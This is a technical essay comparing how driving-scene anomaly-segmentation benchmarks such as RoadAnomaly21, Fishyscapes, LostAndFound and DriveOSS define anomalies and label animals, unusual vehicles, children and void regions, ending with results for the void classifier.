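For StreetHazards, Hendrycks and colleagues controlled the whole simulated world. They trained on 12 classes and inserted the anomalous objects only into the test scenes. They excluded from the anomalies any objects that already occurred in the simulator, such as playground equipment and trees. Only a simulated world lets a benchmark maker verify the never-seen rule, at least for the street images.

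The class-definition rule works less well in StreetHazards. The 12 classes include "vehicle", yet the inserted anomalies include motorcycles, fire trucks, tractors and trailers, which are all vehicles in ordinary English. The classes also include "background", which covers everything without a class of its own, so strictly speaking every object fits the list. An anomaly label in StreetHazards means that the benchmark makers inserted the object, and an annotator who had only the class names could not reproduce the label.

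Simulation allows StreetHazards to include a wide variety of objects, such as whales, submarines, grandfather clocks and a lunar module. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the objects' sizes and positions may be unrealistic, and Bogdoll and colleagues note that most of the objects are not in places that matter for driving. StreetHazards is better suited to testing whether a detector finds new kinds of object than to estimating how it would perform on a real road.

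### Odd examples of known classes

The odd-instance rule uses "anomaly" in almost the opposite sense from most benchmarks. In their 2025 survey, Shoeb and colleagues use the word only for rare or unusual instances within a known distribution, such as an atypical type of vehicle. They call an object from an entirely unknown category "out-of-distribution". They note that the literature has no universally accepted definition of that term, and they present the distinction as a convention for their survey.

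Other authors use "out-of-distribution" and "anomaly" interchangeably. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduce out-of-distribution objects in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* and call them anomalies from then on. What Shoeb and colleagues call out-of-distribution segmentation is therefore roughly what Chan and colleagues call anomaly segmentation, and Shoeb and colleagues' survey even uses RoadObstacle21 as one of its two test sets. For comparing papers, the test set's labels are a better guide than the term in the title.

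A car shaped like a giant shoe is still a car, but a network may not recognise it, and a wrong label could be dangerous. However, Shoeb and colleagues also say that a model may classify such an instance correctly. If the network labels a bright pink car "car", the label map is right and an alarm adds nothing. A rule that counts odd instances as anomalies also doesn't tell an annotator how rare a paint colour has to be, because unusualness is a matter of degree. Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by not counting new colours at all.

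Chan and colleagues treat a tractor as an anomaly because it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. Under Shoeb and colleagues' definitions, it could be an anomaly, because it is an atypical vehicle, or out-of-distribution, because the network never learned that category. The label depends on whether the relevant category is "vehicle" or "tractor", so unclear borders between classes are a problem under their rule too.

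### Five objects under the five rules

The table applies each rule to the same five objects. The first two columns of verdicts assume a network trained on Cityscapes, and the held-out column follows BDD-Anomaly.

| Object | Fits no class | Never seen | Held out | Obstacle on the road | Odd instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | anomaly | probably an anomaly | not one of the three anomaly classes | yes | no, an unknown category |
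| Ordinary bicycle | known | known | anomaly | yes | no |
| Tractor | anomaly | anomaly | not one of the three anomaly classes | yes | depends on how broad the category is |
| Cardboard box | anomaly | probably not an anomaly | not one of the three anomaly classes | yes | no, an unknown category |
| Oddly coloured car | known | known, if only the kind of object matters | known | yes | anomaly |

No object gets the same verdict in every column. The entries for the never-seen rule are the least certain. Chan and colleagues state that tractors do not appear in Cityscapes, but the verdicts on the deer and the box depend on guesses about what the "dynamic" label contains. The obstacle column is the easiest to fill in, although every "yes" becomes "not scored" if the object is on the pavement.

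The held-out column is also incomplete. In BDD-Anomaly, a deer is neither an anomaly nor a known object, because BDD100K has no deer class. Flagging a deer is sensible, but a detector gets no credit for it. Some rows would be different for StreetHazards, because its inserted objects include tractors.

### The same rule with a longer class list

Two benchmarks that share a rule can still treat the same object differently because their class lists differ. For example, Galesso and colleagues apply the class-definition rule in ADE-OoD, a test set of 111 indoor and outdoor photographs, but they take the 150 classes of ADE20k, a general scene dataset, as known. They give computers, street lights and rivers as examples of known classes, and kites, pizza cutters and disc golf baskets as examples of unknown objects.

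ADE-OoD takes its known classes from the standard 150-class list of ADE20k, which has a single class called "animal". A deer is therefore a known object in ADE-OoD, although it is an anomaly in RoadAnomaly21. The list also has classes for bicycles and boxes, so a cardboard box is known as well. All twelve kinds of object that Blum and colleagues pasted into Fishyscapes Static fit a class on the ADE20k list, so none of them would count as an anomaly if that list were used there.

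Galesso and colleagues also avoided borderline objects instead of deciding whether they were anomalies. They looked for ADE20k images with large unlabelled regions and for images from another collection, OpenImages, that show things ADE20k does not label. They then discarded images with ambiguous content, ran strong segmentation models on the rest and inspected the predictions by hand. This makes the labels easy to defend, but a score on ADE-OoD is weak evidence of how a detector handles objects such as a tractor, which a network might reasonably confuse with a truck.

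Assumptions built into a detector can fail when the class list changes. Mask2Anomaly suppresses anomaly scores on background-type classes other than road, which works well in street scenes. Its AP on RoadAnomaly21 was 88.7, close to the 90.8 of the detector that Galesso and colleagues propose, but on ADE-OoD it was 18.2 against 63.0. Galesso and colleagues attribute the weak result to this suppression, though the photographs in ADE-OoD are also much more varied, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

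### Adding location and danger to the definition

Applied literally, the class-definition rule makes far too much of a street image anomalous. Mountains, billboards and twigs fit none of the 19 classes, but few people would want a car to react to all of them. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues label uninteresting objects as void. Later benchmark makers have tried to define what makes an object interesting.

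For their ComsAmy benchmark, Xia and colleagues require an anomaly to belong to none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, to be in the driving area or able to move into it, and to be large or heavy enough for a collision to affect the car. An object that meets only the first condition is labeled void. A roadside billboard fails the second condition, and small twigs fail the third. A deer on the verge meets both, since it could step onto the road.

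These conditions match what a driver would worry about, but they are harder to annotate, because someone labelling a photograph has to judge whether an object might move and how much it weighs. A cardboard box, for example, may do no harm if it is empty and a lot if it is full, but it looks the same either way. Xia and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed on such cases.

CODA is a group of datasets that marks anomalies with boxes instead of pixels. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, an object qualifies as an anomaly in CODA if it might block the car or if it belongs to no typical category. ComsAmy requires both novelty and danger. CODA's anomaly groups include familiar kinds of object, such as pedestrians and cyclists, which could not qualify in ComsAmy.

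In DriveOSS, the October 2026 test set for laser scans and camera images, Yan and colleagues define anomalies as unknown physical obstacles that pose a collision or navigation risk. Their annotators judge an object's position rather than its danger, labelling it an outlier if it fits none of the 19 known classes and is on the drivable surface or immediately next to it. They put permanent fixtures away from the road, such as bus shelters and benches, in a separate class that is excluded from scoring. A bin therefore counts as an outlier at the kerb but is not scored on the far side of the pavement. Cardboard boxes count as outliers whatever they contain.

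The 19 known classes in DriveOSS follow SemanticKITTI, a dataset of labelled laser scans, rather than Cityscapes, which also has 19 classes. SemanticKITTI includes a general class for other vehicles, so a tractor would probably be known in DriveOSS, although it is an anomaly in RoadAnomaly21.

| Test set | Known classes | Further condition for an anomaly | Unknown objects that fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
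| RoadAnomaly21 | 19 from Cityscapes | of interest in a street scene | void |
| ComsAmy | 19 from Cityscapes | can be in the driving area, and large or heavy enough to matter | void |
| DriveOSS | 19 from SemanticKITTI | on or right beside the drivable surface | ignored in scoring |
| ADE-OoD | 150 from ADE20k | clear and unambiguous | image left out |

Position is easier to judge than weight, so two annotators would probably agree more often under the DriveOSS rule than under the ComsAmy rule. However, an animal a few metres from the road is an anomaly in ComsAmy and may not be one in DriveOSS. The benchmark maker's choice depends on whether the test should cover things that could become dangerous or only things already in or beside the car's path.

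A test set with sufficiently detailed labels can support more than one rule. DriveOSS keeps the labels of all 19 known classes in its anomaly scenes, along with the outlier class and the ignored categories. A user could therefore apply the obstacle rule to the same scans by also counting known objects on the road as anomalies, or treat bicycles as anomalies for a network that never learned them. This isn't possible when the only labels are "anomaly", "not anomaly" and "void", because the bicycle pixels can't be separated from the other "not anomaly" pixels. In 2025 Shoeb and colleagues still described the lack of benchmarks with labels for both known and unknown classes as a problem, but DriveOSS now has both, as does ISSU, a large camera benchmark used in *SAFe* (2026).

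## Labelling animals, unusual vehicles, children and bicycles

Annotators given the same rule will agree about most objects in a street photograph, but they are much less likely to agree about animals, unusual vehicles, children and bicycles, which make up a large part of the existing test sets.

### Animals: no class, but perhaps some examples

Blum and colleagues chose animals for Fishyscapes Static as objects that Cityscapes does not contain, but Cordts and colleagues give animals as an example of the ignored label "dynamic". Both can be right if Blum and colleagues meant that Cityscapes has no class for animals such as dogs, which may still appear in its images.

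Blum and colleagues may also have meant only the photographs into which they pasted objects. These came from the Cityscapes validation set, whose limited variety the team considered important for ensuring that the pasted kinds of object were not already there. As a further precaution, they excluded all pixels labelled void in Cityscapes from the scoring, because these might be borderline anomalies. If a photograph did contain a real dog, the scoring would ignore it but count a pasted dog next to it as an anomaly. The labels in Fishyscapes Static therefore remain valid even if the claim about the images is wrong.

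The original Cityscapes labels can't show how many animals the images contain. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an answer. Annotators searched eleven driving datasets by hand for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. They checked 24,998 Cityscapes images and found 75 of the 90 classes in the training and validation parts. Cordts and Enzweiler, who co-wrote the Cityscapes paper, took part in the project.

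Eight of the 90 classes are live animals (cat, cow, deer, dog, donkey, horse, sheep and wildlife), and five more are animal statues. Fifteen classes did not appear in Cityscapes. Based on that total alone, all 13 animal classes could be among them, though that would be surprising for street scenes from 50 cities.

Embacher and colleagues provide the boxes for the training and validation images, so anyone can count them. The count might miss distant dogs, because the annotators marked only recognisable objects that were less than 90 percent hidden. It would also include boxes from the many Cityscapes images that have only coarse labels, which not every network trains on.

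The number would change little for most detectors, because training usually skips "dynamic" pixels. The difference matters more for detectors that learn from void pixels, since a dog in the test set would resemble something they learned to flag.

Safety is another argument for labelling animals as anomalies. *OoDIS* describes a collision with livestock or lost cargo as potentially life-threatening. This argument is convincing for a cow but not for a sparrow. Xia and colleagues include animals among the anomaly types in ComsAmy, but their condition on size and weight should make a sparrow void. In Fishyscapes Static, birds are anomalies wherever they appear. Blum and colleagues placed birds more often in the upper half of the image and mammals more often in the lower half.

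The table shows the label that follows from each benchmark's rule.

| Animal | Test set | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dog pasted into the photograph | Fishyscapes Static | anomaly |
| Dog already in the Cityscapes photograph | Fishyscapes Static | void |
| Dog that is not one of the road hazards | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | void |
| Cow on the road | RoadAnomaly21 and ComsAmy | anomaly |
| Sparrow on the road | ComsAmy | void |
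| Any animal | ADE-OoD | known |

The third row follows from how Blum and colleagues relabelled the LostAndFound images. They marked the road hazards as anomalies, everything that belongs to a Cityscapes class as background, and everything else as void. So a live dog on the pavement is void, even though a toy dog placed on the road is an anomaly.

For a test set built on the 19 Cityscapes classes, "anomaly" is the better label for an animal that could endanger a car, because none of those classes includes animals.

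### How much of RoadAnomaly21 depends on animals

Chan and colleagues sort the 100 images in RoadAnomaly21 by the anomalies they contain:

| Anomalies in the image | Images |
|---|---|
| Only animals | 59 |
| Only vehicles | 23 |
| Other objects, such as cones and tents | 11 |
| Both animals and vehicles | 7 |

Two thirds of the images contain animals. If Chan and colleagues had made animals void, 59 images would have no anomaly pixels left, and the results would depend on the other 41. If they had treated animals as known, flagging a cow as an anomaly would count as a false alarm.

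The mixture of objects in the dataset reflects what people photograph and share, not how often each kind of object appears on roads. Chan and colleagues collected openly licensed web photographs of street scenes with at least one anomaly, and a cow on a mountain road makes a more appealing picture than a lost exhaust pipe. A high score on RoadAnomaly21 is therefore mostly evidence that a detector finds animals.

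The older Road Anomaly set covers similar objects. EPFL, the Swiss university that hosts it, lists animals, rocks and traffic cones among its contents. Its label files have only two values, background and anomaly, so the annotators could not exclude doubtful objects. For RoadAnomaly21, Chan and colleagues added the void label, corrected labelling mistakes, dropped images that were low quality or did not clearly show a road, and added 68 new ones. About 32 of the original 60 images seem to remain. Scores on the two sets are therefore not interchangeable, despite the similar names.

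Traffic cones, like animals, fit none of the 19 classes. As movable objects, they would fall under "dynamic" in Cityscapes. They are probably common in its images, since most cities have roadworks. An annotator who accepts cones as anomalies therefore has little reason to reject dogs just because Cityscapes might contain a few.

### Vehicles that half fit a class

An animal clearly belongs to none of the 19 classes, but almost every odd vehicle resembles one of them. A van belongs to a known class whether it counts as a car or a truck. Rickshaws are more difficult, and Chan and colleagues give them as an example of an unclear class boundary but also list them among the vehicle anomalies, together with jet skis and carriages, in their analysis by object category.

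Under their labelling policy, they could also have marked rickshaws as void because they are ambiguous cases. They report that methods designed for anomaly segmentation do worse on the vehicles than on the other categories, and conclude that their choice of vehicles is rather challenging. Part of the difficulty may come from debatable labels such as the one for rickshaws.

| Vehicle | Closest Cityscapes definition | RoadAnomaly21 | Class in SearchAD |
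|---|---|---|---|
| Van | car or truck | not anomaly | none |
| Rickshaw | none that names it | anomaly | perhaps "three wheeler" |
| Tractor | none that names it; truck is closest | anomaly | tractor |
| Carriage | trailer, at a stretch | anomaly | carriage |
| Jet ski | none | anomaly | none |
| Caravan | caravan, outside the 19 | anomaly, if the policy is applied literally | caravan trailer |
| Boat trailer | trailer, outside the 19 | anomaly | boat trailer |

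Tractors are anomalies under the class-definition rule, because the definition of "truck" does not include them. Chan and colleagues also say that tractors do not appear in Cityscapes. This can be checked using SearchAD, which has a "tractor" class. If its annotators found tractors in the Cityscapes images, tractors would still be anomalies under the rule, but they would no longer be clear examples of something a network has never seen.

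Whether a carriage counts as a trailer depends on how literally one reads the definition. The Cityscapes definition covers trailers "attached to any vehicle" apart from trucks, and a horse is not a vehicle, but Embacher and colleagues list carriages under trailers. The carriage is outside the 19 classes either way, so the choice does not affect its anomaly label. The horse pulling it is an animal, and so also an anomaly. Some of the seven RoadAnomaly21 images with both animals and vehicles may show a horse and carriage.

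A jet ski is the clearest vehicle anomaly of the group, but street photographs usually show it on a trailer. The trailer is also outside the 19 classes, so an annotator can mark both as anomalous without drawing a boundary between them. If the jet ski is on the bed of a pickup, which belongs to a known class, the annotator has to separate the load from the vehicle or state in the guidelines that loads take the label of whatever carries them.

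Caravans and trailers have Cityscapes labels but are not among the 19 classes, so the policy, read literally, makes them anomalies. A user of the test set may find this odd, because caravans are common in Dutch and German holiday traffic. A benchmark maker who finds this unacceptable should add "caravan" to the class list and require networks to learn it. Relabelling caravans as known in the test set alone would penalise a detector for flagging objects for which its network has no suitable class.

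Drivers need a separate decision. The Cityscapes definition of "rider" mentions people on road-cleaning cars, although no vehicle definition mentions the machine itself. By the same logic, someone driving an open tractor is a rider and so known, while the tractor is an anomaly. A driver in a closed cab is visible only through the glass and is therefore labelled as part of the tractor, following the Cityscapes rule for car windows. This distinction affects few pixels, but an annotator who ignores it will mark some people as anomalies and others as known for no stated reason.

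### What a finer class list would change

Embacher and colleagues count 66 original classes in Mapillary Vistas, 30 in the India Driving Dataset and 26 in WildDash 2, compared with 30 in Cityscapes. These totals include background classes such as road and sky. The India Driving Dataset has as many classes as Cityscapes, but they were chosen for Indian roads, where a rickshaw is ordinary traffic, so lists of the same size can cover different vehicles. An annotator moving to one of these lists has to check its definitions object by object, as well as which classes the network learned, since the two can differ, as they do with Cityscapes.

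SearchAD's list contains search terms for images, not segmentation classes, but if a network learned all 90 in addition to the usual 19 classes, tractors, carriages, caravans, boat trailers and most of the animals would be known objects. Of the vehicles in the table, only the jet ski would certainly remain an anomaly, and the rickshaw's status would depend on what "three wheeler" covers. Most of the images in RoadAnomaly21 would probably no longer contain any anomalies.

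A longer class list adds borderline cases. Embacher and colleagues separate live horses from statues of horses, and recreational vehicles from caravan trailers, whereas Cityscapes has one caravan class for anything with living quarters. They say they tried to choose classes that were as unambiguous as possible, but labellers still have more distinctions to make. Rare classes also have few examples. In SearchAD, 76 percent of the training images with a caravan trailer come from a single dataset of traffic signs. A network that has seen caravans mostly in one kind of photograph may fail to recognise them in others, even though the class list includes them.

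### Children and bicycles in LostAndFound

Children and bicycles are anomalies in LostAndFound because Pinggera and colleagues designed it for a different task, detecting anything small and dangerous on the road. Their method used two cameras to test whether a patch of the image stands up from the road surface, so it needed no list of classes. Bogdoll and colleagues list the dataset's categories as standard objects, random hazards, "emotional" hazards such as animals or toys, random non-hazards, and humans. A child on the road belongs in such a collection, regardless of what a segmentation network has learned about people.

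The labels became a problem when researchers used the set to test detectors based on Cityscapes. The Cityscapes class "person" includes children and babies, and "bicycle" is also a class, so a detector loses recall when its network recognises a child or a bicycle. Chan and colleagues also call the labelling inconsistent because it treats children, but not other people, as anomalies. This difference probably arose because Pinggera and colleagues labelled only the free road surface and the hazards on it, so adults elsewhere in the scene got no label of their own.

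Blum and colleagues removed every video sequence in which the hazard was a child or a bicycle before they built Fishyscapes LostAndFound. Chan and colleagues also filtered such cases out of the test images for LostAndFound-NoKnown, and they removed invalid annotations.

| | Before the filter | After | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,203 | 1,043 | 160 (13 percent) |
| Labelled components | 1,864 | 1,709 | 155 (8 percent) |
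| Scenes | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Types of anomaly, as Chan and colleagues count them | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The filter removed more images than components, so at least five of the removed images contained no labelled hazard. These are probably among the invalid annotations. Few other hazards can have been lost with the children and bicycles, because the removed images averaged fewer than one component each, compared with 1.6 in the images that remain. Removing whole images would lose more hazards in a set with crowded scenes, where it would be better to change the child's label and keep the image.

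Published counts for LostAndFound differ, so a paper should state which version it used. Pinggera and colleagues describe 1,068 test images and 37 types of object. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue and Chan and colleagues both list 1,203 test images, so the release has apparently gained 135 test images since the original paper. Chan and colleagues count nine types of anomaly, which may be only the nine test objects that don't appear in the LostAndFound training images.

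Children should be kept in an obstacle test, but in an anomaly test for networks with a "person" class they should be labelled "not anomaly", however dangerous the situation.

### Seven hazard types that count as background

A less visible decision in the LostAndFound label file is to count some object types as background. DHBW Stuttgart's *Cityscapes labels*, a copy of that file on the university's website, lists 42 numbered object types and gives each a training ID. The IDs are 0 for background, 1 for free road and 2 for an obstacle. Thirty-five types have the ID 2, and the other seven (30, 32, 33, 35, 36, 37 and 38) have the ID 0. Anyone who uses the training IDs therefore treats one sixth of the object types as background.

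The file identifies the objects only by number, and their names are in a separate table published with the dataset. The likely reason for the exception is height, since Pinggera and colleagues treated some very flat objects, under 5 centimetres high, as non-hazardous and left them out of their results. Their example is a flat piece of wood, which they mark in a different colour from a pallet and a football in the same scene. The "random non-hazards" that Bogdoll and colleagues list may well be the same objects. Children are probably not among the seven types, since Chan and colleagues found them labelled as anomalies.

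The exception makes sense for a stereo method, because a car can drive over a thin board, but it suits a single-image detector less well. Pinggera and colleagues criticise an earlier appearance-based method for reacting to harmless flat objects, and most current anomaly detectors also judge by appearance. A board fits none of the 19 classes, so it is an anomaly under the class-definition rule. Under the ComsAmy conditions it would be void, because a collision would hardly affect the car.

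If only the road is scored, ID 0 usually means "ignore", and flagging the board doesn't affect a detector's score. If the whole image is scored and ID 0 means "known", flagging the board is a false positive.

The numbering also makes it easy to make mistakes. Type 30 has original ID 31, type 32 has ID 33, and so on, so someone who filters by the wrong column removes the wrong objects. The training IDs 0, 1 and 2 mean road, sidewalk and building in Cityscapes, and code written for one dataset will misread the other without an error message.

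### Wrong labels in BDD-Anomaly

The labels for children in LostAndFound follow from a different rule. BDD-Anomaly also contains plain mistakes, such as known objects labelled "train" or "bicycle", which are two of its three anomaly classes. Chan and colleagues show examples and say that several such errors prevent a proper evaluation, but they do not give a count.

A few labelling errors can matter if the objects are large. Anomalies cover 0.83 percent of the pixels in the 810 test images, equivalent to about 6.7 full images. If a lorry fills 10 percent of one image and an annotator has labelled it a train, the mistake accounts for about 1.5 percent of all anomaly pixels in the set. A detector that correctly treats the lorry as familiar then loses recall. A missed anomaly would instead affect the training data, because Hendrycks and colleagues used the labels to decide which images to remove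 from training. An image with an unlabelled motorcycle would have stayed in.

A benchmark maker who reuses existing labels can find the most damaging errors with little effort by checking the largest anomaly components first. It also helps to inspect components that a strong segmentation network confidently assigns to a known class. Some will be real failures of the network, which the annotator has to keep, and others will be labelling errors, such as lorries marked as anomalies.

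### A decision procedure for a new object

The following steps are for labelling a test set under the class-definition rule, with the 19 Cityscapes evaluation classes as the known classes. For an obstacle test, labellers only need to decide whether the object is on the road.

1. **Separate the parts.** A rider, a mount, a trailer and a load may each need their own label. Parts visible only through a window or a hole stay with the object around them.
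2. **Compare each part with the written definitions of the 19 classes.** If it fits one, it is "not anomaly", even if it looks strange. If it could belong to either of two evaluation classes, as a van might, there is no need to choose.
3. **Look for a real conflict.** Some objects have a good claim to an evaluation class and an equally good claim to lie outside all of them. Make them void, unless the guidelines already contain a decision for that kind of object.
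4. **Apply any further condition,** such as weight or distance from the road. An object that fits no class and meets the condition is an anomaly. One that fails it is void.
5. **Record what the object is,** and note whether the Cityscapes definitions name it as an example of an ignored label.

The third step, labelling an object void, can be overused. Objects that nearly fit a class, such as rickshaws, are among the hardest for a detector, and a benchmark that makes all of them void becomes too easy. It is reasonable to use void only when two annotators have read the definitions and still disagree. Once they have settled a case, the decision should go into the guidelines so that later rickshaws get the same label.

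| New object | Reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete mixer | a kind of truck | not anomaly |
| Forklift with an open cab | the operator is a rider; no definition fits the machine | operator not anomaly, forklift anomaly |
| Child riding a toy car | the child is a rider; a toy is not a car in the sense of the definition | child not anomaly, toy anomaly |
| Motor rickshaw | could be a car, a motorcycle or neither | void until the guidelines decide |
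| Pony on the verge | fits no class and could step onto the road | anomaly, with a note that "dynamic" includes animals |
| Pigeon at the kerb | fits no class | void if there is a weight condition, otherwise anomaly |
| Pushchair with a visible baby | the baby is a person; no class fits the pushchair | baby not anomaly, pushchair anomaly, with a note that "dynamic" includes pushchairs |

Many people will think it wrong to label the pushchair an anomaly, since pushchairs are common on pavements. The note from the fifth step lets users compute the score with and without such objects, so those who disagree about pushchairs do not have to label the images again. Similarly, Pinggera and colleagues gave every object in LostAndFound its own ID so that others could later sort the objects into finer groups.

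## Handling void regions and ambiguous pixels

Mountains, lakes, street lights and the backs of traffic signs fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. A labeller still has to give the pixels of these objects one of the three ground-truth values, and that choice determines how the benchmark scores a detector that flags them.

| Label given to the mountain | Detector flags it | Detector leaves it alone |
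|---|---|---|
| anomaly | true positive, raises recall | false negative, lowers recall |
| not anomaly | false positive, lowers precision | true negative |
| void | no effect | no effect |

Under a literal reading of the class-definition rule, void pixels count as anomalies, but labeling them that way rewards a detector for reacting to scenery. They can also far outnumber the pixels of real anomalies. In the public validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, excluded pixels cover 18.6 percent of the image area and hazards only 0.23 percent. If all the excluded pixels counted as anomalies, hazards would make up about 1 percent of the anomaly pixels, and the score would hardly depend on them.

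In practice, a car should not brake for mountains, which is a reason to label them "not anomaly". But an alarm there still points to a real error in the label map. *Exemplar-Based Open-Set Panoptic Segmentation Network* (2021) gives a toy example of this problem, in which a model correctly finds an unknown object but the detection counts as a false positive because the object is missing from the ground truth.

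Labeling those pixels void avoids both problems but excludes them from the score, so a detector that raises an alarm at every street light can score as well as one that never does.

### What the benchmarks exclude

For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues could exclude the void pixels of the original Cityscapes images without new labelling. They count only the 19 evaluation classes as known, so the excluded pixels appear to include bridges and caravans as well as the catch-all labels.

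Fishyscapes LostAndFound needed new labels for everything around the road. Annotators mark anything that is neither in a Cityscapes class nor a hazard as void, so they don't have to decide whether a bin or a lamp is interesting.

RoadAnomaly21 requires a judgment about which objects outside the Cityscapes classes are anomalies and which are void. In *Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides about the benchmark, Chan, Lis and colleagues show a street scene in which a horse-drawn carriage and its horses are anomalies, but the parasols and a chair in the background are void. In Fishyscapes Static, a chair pasted anywhere in the image is an anomaly. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the void area of RoadAnomaly21 as background "stuff" absent from Cityscapes, where "stuff" means shapeless regions such as water. That description covers a lake and probably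 a mountain but not the chair, so the benchmark's void label includes more than the survey describes.

Benchmark makers disagree most about objects that were visible in the training images but had no class to learn. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set of laser scans with hazards on the road. The researchers leave parking meters, utility boxes and lamps unlabelled and do not score them. Their reason is that current detectors react strongly to objects that training ignored, which could distort the results. That reaction is useful evidence because the training loss alone does not determine how networks treat ignored objects.

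Nekrasov and colleagues noticed the problem partly by inspecting their baseline detectors' predictions. This method is risky because excluding whatever the baselines flag makes them look better. It is safer to use the training labels to decide which objects to exclude. Nekrasov and colleagues also studied those labels to choose hazards that match nothing in the "other object" class, which typically holds benches, garbage bins and advertisement posts.

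*Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (Sodano, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) presents PANIC, a set of 800 street images from Bonn with 58 unknown categories. The anomalies in its validation set are objects that appear in the void areas of Cityscapes, such as garbage bins, parking meters and monuments. The test set is meant to contain only kinds of anomaly that don't appear in Cityscapes at all. A threshold tuned on the validation images may therefore not suit the test images, because a network trained on Cityscapes has already seen the validation objects.

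A garbage bin is therefore an anomaly in PANIC but is not scored in STU. *Prior2Former* (Schmidt, Körner and colleagues, 2025) shows its detector flagging trash bins in a LostAndFound scene and presents this as a success, although the benchmark ignores that part of the image.

### Two kinds of doubt in RoadAnomaly21

Chan and colleagues label regions that fit no class clearly as anomalies and ambiguous cases as void. These conditions overlap, but the policy is workable if they cover different kinds of doubt.

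An annotator labeling a rickshaw knows what the object is and is unsure only about its class. Chan and colleagues count rickshaws as anomalies, which fits this reading. Void is the right label for a dark shape under distant trees, because the annotator doesn't know what the object is.

Unfamiliar scenery is another case, and the one Chan and colleagues mention. An annotator may recognise a pavement under deep snow, but it looks so unlike anything in Cityscapes that a high anomaly score would reflect the snow and not an unknown object. Chan and colleagues make such regions void because the benchmark is supposed to measure the detection of new kinds of object.

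Before applying the anomaly condition, an annotator also has to decide whether the object is of interest, because otherwise every mountain would count as an anomaly.

In RoadObstacle21, the same team counts unfamiliar scenery as normal, so an alarm on an odd-looking patch of road is a false positive. A detector that confuses strange surroundings with strange objects is penalised there but can escape the penalty in RoadAnomaly21. The stricter treatment is a better test of how a detector would behave in a car. It is also easier to apply in RoadObstacle21, where annotators only have to recognise the road, than in web photographs from all over the world.

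Nekrasov and colleagues told their annotators to mark known objects and anomalies with great care, but let them leave larger areas unlabelled where they were unsure. This is sensible because an overly generous void area removes some test pixels, whereas a wrong anomaly label penalises detectors that were right. It would also help to store the reason for each void region, which the Cityscapes label maps do not record.

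### Gaps inside objects

Cordts and colleagues treat holes as part of the object around them, so under their rule the street between the spokes of a carriage wheel would count as anomalous. Chan and colleagues instead label such gaps void, both in the carriage scene and in a RoadObstacle21 image of a basket on the road.

Suppose a wheel covers 1,000 pixels, of which 600 show wood and 400 show the road through the gaps. The outcome depends on the label of those 400 pixels.

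| Label of the gaps | Detector marks only the wood | Detector marks the whole wheel |
|---|---|---|
| anomaly, as part of the wheel | recall 60 percent | perfect |
| not anomaly, as road | perfect | precision 60 percent |
| void | perfect | perfect |

Background visible through holes in an object, such as the gaps in a wheel, is best labelled void. Cityscapes labels fill in such holes, so a detector built on a network trained with them may well do the same, and counting this as an error would penalise the detector for matching its training data. Labelling the gaps void also poses no safety problem, because a car cannot drive through them.

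The drawback is the extra work of outlining the gaps, which Cordts and colleagues wanted to avoid. Annotators also need a rule for openings that the object does not fully enclose, such as the space between a cow's legs, and animals are the most common anomalies in RoadAnomaly21. A void gap that runs across an object also complicates component scores, because it splits the object into two components.

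### How much of each test set is excluded

Chan and colleagues publish the percentages of anomaly and known pixels for several test sets, and the remaining pixels are excluded. For Fishyscapes Static, the excluded share can be estimated from the pixel counts that Blum and colleagues give, about 45 million anomalous and 1.8 billion known pixels. This estimate is rough because the counts are rounded and it is unclear whether they include the 30 validation images.

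| Test set | Anomaly (%) | Known (%) | Excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83 | 82.17 | 4.0 |
| Fishyscapes Static | about 2 | about 85 | 12 to 15 |
| BDD-Anomaly | 0.83 | 81.28 | 17.9 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 0.23 | 81.13 | 18.6 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12 | 39.08 | 60.8 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 0.12 | 15.31 | 84.6 |

RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown have high void shares because only the road is evaluated. This restriction was deliberate in RoadObstacle21, but in LostAndFound it is a by-product of the original labelling. Buildings and parked cars there are void because nobody labelled them, not because anyone judged them ambiguous.

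The share of excluded pixels depends largely on how much the annotators label. Fishyscapes LostAndFound uses images from the LostAndFound recordings, but Blum and colleagues also labelled the surroundings, which reduced the excluded share from 85 percent to about 19 percent.

LostAndFound excludes 19 percent of its pixels, compared with 4 percent in RoadAnomaly21. Much of the LostAndFound share probably comes from the recording car and the unusable strips along the image borders, which appear in every frame because the dataset used the same camera setup as Cityscapes. The photographs in RoadAnomaly21 come from the web, and Chan and colleagues cropped them to standard sizes, so most are unlikely to show a recording car. The gap therefore doesn't prove that one team was less sure of its labels.

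### The void classifier

Some detectors use void pixels as training examples of the unknown. The simplest is the void classifier, which Blum and colleagues included in Fishyscapes in 2019. It gives the segmentation network a twentieth output and trains it on the void pixels of Cityscapes, which the loss would otherwise leave out. The anomaly score of a pixel is the probability of that output:

score = p(void) = exp(z_void) / (exp(z_void) + Σ exp(z_k)), with the sum over the 19 known classes

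Blum and colleagues used void pixels as examples of unknown objects to avoid training the detector on the test anomalies. They had cut the objects pasted into Fishyscapes Static from Pascal VOC, a general collection of photographs, so training on Pascal VOC would have shown the detector those anomalies in advance. Anyone who rebuilds the method should check which pixels it trains on, because using every pixel with the training ID 255 also teaches the network to treat the bonnet of the recording car as an unknown object.

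In 2021, Chan and colleagues tested the void classifier on four datasets. The table compares its AP with the AP of the simple probability score and of random scores.

| Test set | Void classifier | Simple probability score | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 36.8 | 28.0 | 14.4 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 11.7 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 0.3 |
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | 4.4 | 30.1 | 0.8 |

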